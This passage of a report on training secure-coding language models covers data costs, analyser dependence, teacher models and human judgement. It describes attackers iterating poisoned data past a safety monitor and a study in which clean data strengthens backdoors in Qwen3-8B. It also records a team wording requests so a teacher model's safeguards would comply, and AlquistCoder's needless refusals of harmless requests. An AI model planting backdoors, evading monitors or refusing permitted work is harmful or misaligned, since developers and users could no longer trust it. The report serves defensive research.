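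The researchers deliberately favoured the attacker, and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences. An outsider who could not test data against the monitor would have a harder time getting data past it. But the result means that passing the monitor is weak evidence that data is safe if its maker has had many chances to learn what passes. Defenders can also use the same method to find examples that get past the monitor, then use those examples to improve it.

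Screening usually examines each example, or each dataset, separately. In November 2026, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues showed in *Homeopathic Learning* that such screening can miss an effect that appears only when datasets are combined. They studied poisoned data, which are examples that an attacker adds to teach a model a hidden behaviour. The behaviour is called a backdoor if it appears only when a prompt contains a particular cue.

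In several experiments, poisoned examples had little effect alone but created a backdoor once the researchers mixed in clean examples of the same kind. For instance, they trained Qwen3-8B on answers that exploited the way a task was graded, all with the same unusual instruction in the prompt. With that instruction, 6.7% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, not far above the untrained model's 4.3%. When clean answers with a normal instruction made up most of a training set of the same size, the rate with the unusual instruction rose to 15.7%, while the rate with the normal instruction stayed close to that of the untrained model.

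Clarke and colleagues think this happens because the clean examples provide a contrast. If every example of a task contains both the cue and the bad behaviour, little in the training data links the behaviour to the cue in particular. Clean examples of the same task provide that link by showing that the behaviour is absent when the cue is. In the same way, someone who always takes milk in her coffee and always gets a stomach ache cannot tell whether the coffee or the milk is responsible, but a few cups of black coffee with no ill effects would point to the milk.

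Developers normally mix secure-coding data with a larger set of ordinary programming examples, which could provide this kind of contrast. A developer who buys or downloads secure-coding data therefore can't show that it is safe by training a test model on that data alone. The developer would have to train the test model on the full mixture, and even then the tests may not include the cue. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that reveal where each example came from, such as distinctive templates, before combining datasets, but they have not tested this.

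The language-model experiments used only two small models and purpose-built data, and clean data on unrelated subjects had a weaker effect or none. The experiments did not include secure-coding datasets, so it is unknown how often the effect occurs in practice.

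## What do these methods cost, and who controls the result?

A model can write a secure-coding example for about a cent. Checking the examples, training on them and correcting mistakes can cost much more, though few papers report those costs. The checking tools also influence which mistakes the model learns to avoid, and they often belong to another company.

### What the examples cost

Secure-Instruct gives the clearest account of costs. Li and colleagues paid $114.09 for GPT-4o and $109.74 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write their 15,600 secure snippets. The 200 snippets for each combination of weakness and programming language cost $2.87. At that price, covering a new weakness in six languages would cost about $17, if the analysers had rules for it.

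The table sets this beside figures from earlier sections. The last row is an estimate from the relative costs that Liu, Nguyen and colleagues report:

| What the money bought | Total cost | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|
| 15,600 secure snippets for Secure-Instruct | $223.83 | 1.4 cents |
| 2,000 varied requests for one CWE in ProSec | About $5 | 0.25 cents |
| Data and training for one 32-billion-parameter SecPI model | Under $100 | – |
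| Three developers' judgements of one pair of programs | $6.10 | $6.10 |
| Llama-3.1-405B's judgement of one pair | About 6 cents | 6 cents |

Pipelines also discard much of what they generate. On Secure-Instruct's vulnerable-first route, the teacher models generated between four and five programs for each pair that was kept. In PurpCode's rule-learning stage, Liu, Diwan and colleagues kept at most one of the eight answers to each of about 32,000 requests. At least 224,000 answers went unused, though each still had to be checked by a scan, a test or a judging model.

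### Computing and human work

Training costs are harder to establish because the running times are not available. Li and colleagues used five RTX A6000 graphics processors, which many university laboratories could afford. The contest version of AlquistCoder needed far more hardware. Kobza and colleagues trained it on 700,000 examples, going through them six times on four large Amazon machines, and then on 22,000 preference pairs with eight H100 processors. They also used six A100s to train the two classifiers.

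Each reinforcement learning update on PurpCode's 14-billion-parameter model took 611 seconds on a machine with H200 processors. A hundred updates would take about 17 hours. If the machine rented for $30 an hour, they would cost about $510, more than twice what Li and colleagues paid for all their secure snippets.

Even modest human checking can cost more than generating the data. Kobza and colleagues read 200 examples from each dataset. If they did this for all eleven task families at two minutes per example, the work took about 73 hours. That would cost about $1,150 at roughly $15.60 an hour, the minimum wage that Liu, Nguyen and colleagues assumed. The 24 person-hours spent on XSCode, PurpCode's over-refusal test, would cost about $375 at the same rate.

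The largest expense is probably the salaries of the people who design the pipeline. The PurpCode paper credits ten people with collecting data or developing prompts, and three of them also wrote verifiers or ran the training. A project based on human rankings would need engineers too, so only part of this expense is specific to the automatic methods.

### Is this cheaper than asking people?

Secure-Instruct's 15,600 snippets cost about as much as having three people judge 37 pairs of programs. The two purchases are not equivalent, because the snippets are new training examples, while the judgements rank existing programs.

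A fairer comparison comes from Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, who gave the same pairs to people and models:

| Judge | Picked the secure program (%) | Picked the correct program (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers | 59.7 | 84.9 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 99.0 | 68.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 96.6 | 55.7 |

On security, the models were cheaper and more accurate than the developers. However, the test covered only kinds of flaws that software already detects, because an analyser had found each flaw and confirmed GPT-4o's repair. On correctness, the developers did much better, partly because they could run the programs. Paying people may therefore make more sense for correctness when a task has no tests.

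Published human preference datasets do not establish a general price for labels either. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used three to five annotators per sample, asked each for a short written reason, and set a higher entry standard for code. Its predecessor, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), hired annotators through Scale AI, which bases pay on the project, the skills required and the local cost of living. The price of labeling general chat in one country is therefore a poor estimate of what it costs to hire a security specialist in another.

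None of these studies trains the same model separately on specialists' rankings and on automatic labels, then compares the cost of each additional answer that both works and is secure. That comparison would show whether the cheaper data is also better value.

Automatic methods are cheaper than human labelling at large scale. For *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) assembled more than 350,000 pairs of programs ranked on correctness, speed, memory use, readability or security. At $6.10 each, human judgements for that many pairs would cost over $2.1 million. They instead took many of their pairs from changes that programmers had already merged into projects on GitHub.

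### Reading and changing the rules

Written rules also give developers control that rankings do not, because anyone on the team can read a rule, object to it and see when it last changed. A ranking records which answer someone preferred, but often not the reason.

AlquistCoder's instructions for revising vulnerable code forbid SHA-256 for password hashing and recommend the slower PBKDF2. SafeCoder's models learned from examples instead, and one became much worse at a password task, possibly because SHA-256 is the right repair in other settings. A written rule can state that exception. If PBKDF2 becomes too weak, the team can change one line instead of searching thousands of programs for the old advice.

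The wording of a rule can have a large effect. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues trained a version of Mistral Nemo to judge pairs of programs according to a written criterion. It picked the secure program 95.2% of the time when the criterion described security, but 82.6% when the researchers left it blank.

Developers can also rebalance the data by category. AlquistCoder's data on user intentions draws on a list of more than 700 topics, from sorting algorithms to spyware, and the team kept adding difficult cases during development. Because each task family has its own lists and templates, the team could regenerate one family without changing the others.

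Even after supervised training on mixed conversations, AlquistCoder sometimes refused a harmless question because the user had earlier asked for something malicious.

The team turned this into a new specification for preference data. For each such conversation, Claude 3.5 wrote a helpful answer, marked as preferred, and a needless refusal, marked as rejected. CodeGuru scanned the preferred answers, and the model then trained on the pairs with DPO. The table follows the system through its versions, in percent:

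| Version | Harmless requests refused after malicious ones | Secure answers on the team's own test |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's original model | 0.0 | 42.8 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 26.0 | 73.6 |
| First version with DPO | 36.5 | 90.0 |
| Second version with DPO | 1.7 | 91.2 |

The second DPO version almost eliminated the needless refusals without making the code less secure. But the paper does not report which change was responsible, or whether the new pairs were already in the first DPO version. The scores also cover the whole system, so a better request classifier could have produced some of the improvement. To isolate the effect of the new pairs, the team would have to train two models that differed only in those pairs.

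After editing a rule, the developer has to regenerate the affected examples, retrain the model and repeat the tests, because the edit doesn't change a model that has already learned the old rule. The developer may also be unable to trace a failure to its source. Engels and Nanda found that deleting suspect prompts and answers did not remove unwanted traits from Gemini.

### Depending on the analyser's owner

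A team that uses a commercial analyser gives some of this control to the company that makes it. CodeGuru's 131 documented Python detectors cannot cover all 943 weaknesses in MITRE's catalogue, and Amazon chose which ones to include. Some detectors concern Amazon's own cloud services, including one for incomplete encryption of stored files. Public code rarely triggers these detectors, so Liu, Diwan and colleagues generated programs that did. As a result, PurpCode received extra training on the correct use of Amazon's products.

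The analyser also affects how heavily a mistake is penalised. Resource leaks are among the most common weaknesses in PurpCode's vulnerable code. In one example, CodeGuru flags the line `open(icon_path, 'wb').write(icon_data)` because the file may stay open if writing fails. Many programmers would call this untidy rather than dangerous. But PurpCode's reward is zero for any reported flaw of medium severity or above, so a program with this leak gets no more reward than one that lets an attacker run commands.

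The company can also withdraw the tool. PurpCode used the command-line version of CodeGuru Reviewer, which stopped accepting new repositories on 7 November 2025, according to *Amazon CodeGuru Reviewer availability change* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. AlquistCoder used a related service, CodeGuru Security, which had an end-of-support date of 20 November 2025, according to AWS's *Getting started with CodeGuru Security*.

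PurpCode's data and training code are public, but a new team would probably need a different analyser to repeat the reinforcement learning. AWS suggests Amazon Q Developer and Amazon Inspector as replacements. An analyser with different rules would produce different rewards, and the new model's scores would not be comparable with the published ones. A team can reduce this risk by using a free analyser such as Bandit and keeping a copy of the exact version, though it would still depend on that tool's rules.

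### What a teacher model brings with it

A teacher model's safeguards limit the data a team can produce. When Kobza and colleagues wanted disguised versions of harmful requests, they told the teacher that the data was for a safety classifier and that they were "not looking for malicious responses." They added the second part because it made the teacher more likely to comply. They used Mistral Large 2, which had weaker safeguards, to generate harmful answers as rejected examples. With a stricter teacher, they might have had fewer examples of what the model should avoid.

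A teacher that judges examples can also be too lenient. In an experiment by Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, Llama-3-8B wrote programs, and either Llama-3-70B or Llama-3-8B itself decided which ones needed revision. Llama-3-70B accepted 17.9% of the programs, while Llama-3-8B accepted 27.2%. A judge trained on Llama-3-8B's revisions picked the secure program 87.0% of the time, compared with 95.7% for a judge trained on Llama-3-70B's revisions.

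The researchers attribute the extra approvals to models' known tendency to favour their own work. But Llama-3-8B may just be worse at finding mistakes, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Either way, the savings from using the same small model as author and critic were not worth the extra approvals.

Terms of use can also constrain these methods, because commercial providers commonly forbid customers from using a model's answers to build a competing model. AlquistCoder's training data included text from models made by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Mistral and OpenAI, so anyone building a product with a similar pipeline would have to check at least four sets of terms.

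### The case for human judgement

*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) separates preferences that have an objectively verifiable best answer, such as correctness and security, from those that don't, such as conciseness. On this view, people are most useful for the second group. The distinction fits a 1,024-bit encryption key, which is too short whatever anyone prefers, but many security decisions depend on how much risk a system's owner will accept.

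In one of PurpCode's synthetic requests, for example, the user wants a program that runs a configurable system command whenever a device sends a notification. The request rules out input validation because the data comes from "trusted internal devices", and it requires the system shell so that users can chain commands. PurpCode's rules warn against this use of the shell. An analyser would give the same warning to the owner of a few gadgets at home, who might reasonably accept the risk, and to a hospital, which should not.

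A hired annotator would not know where the program would run either. The user or someone responsible for the system is often the best judge, so this missing information is a better reason to ask the user a question than to collect more rankings.

Judging what people mean is also difficult to automate. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) tested models on comments from people who had looked for security flaws in code and explained their choices. Some models could identify simple features, such as a mention of a line number, but they struggled to recognise confusion. Defining the categories helped, but more elaborate prompts brought no significant further gain. The models never reached moderate agreement with the human annotators. Judging whether a request is malicious is a different task, but it can require similar inferences from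 a few ambiguous sentences.

Secure code must also be pleasant enough for developers to maintain. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) collected 2,944 pairs of Python programs that differed in comments, modularity, complexity or readability. Three experts from a pool of 73 reviewed each pair. The researchers also asked thirteen models to choose between descriptions of the two options and then between the programs themselves.

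Many models preferred one option in words and the opposite in code. Qwen3-8B's choices in words and code matched 90% of the time, but it was choosing by position and never kept the same option when the researchers swapped the order. In a separate test, Mokhova and colleagues had five models rate the programs as the experts had. GPT-5's ratings had the most human-like distribution overall, but they differed widely from the experts' on individual pairs. Disagreement about taste is not necessarily an error, but a preference that depends on which program comes first is useless as a training signal.

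The best reply to these objections is that people can put their judgement into rules. For example, a security team could decide that the model should use the shell only when a trusted administrator controls the whole command, and should otherwise explain the danger and offer a safer design. The team can discuss that policy openly and apply it to every example. If the team instead ranked hundreds of programs that run system commands, the policy would have to emerge from many separate choices by people who might disagree.

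People still need to look at individual answers to find where a rule fails. Kobza and colleagues gave students and researchers a chat page where they could attack AlquistCoder and report unsafe answers. CodeGuru scanned the code automatically, and the team used confirmed failures as training data. They call this combination "critical" for finding varied errors, but did not measure its effect separately. The most valuable human work may therefore be writing the rules and studying the cases they handle badly.

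### Combining people, principles and automatic rewards

Developers can combine several kinds of training signal. Constitutional AI used both human preferences and written principles, and a coding model could also be rewarded for passing tests and security checks.

The companies behind the strongest coding models do not publish complete training recipes, so outsiders cannot tell how much each training signal contributes to a current model. Paul and colleagues report that published methods of further training for code mostly rely on running programs and avoid reward models. They consider this too narrow because tests require code that can run by itself and analysers mostly look for predefined patterns.

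Their alternative is a family of reward models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. A developer can use one to score a program on any combination of the five qualities in their data, so the same model could favour security for a payment system and readability for a classroom exercise. This restores some control over priorities without a new round of rankings. But the scores can still be wrong, and a developer who uses them as a reward would need separate tests to catch over-optimisation.
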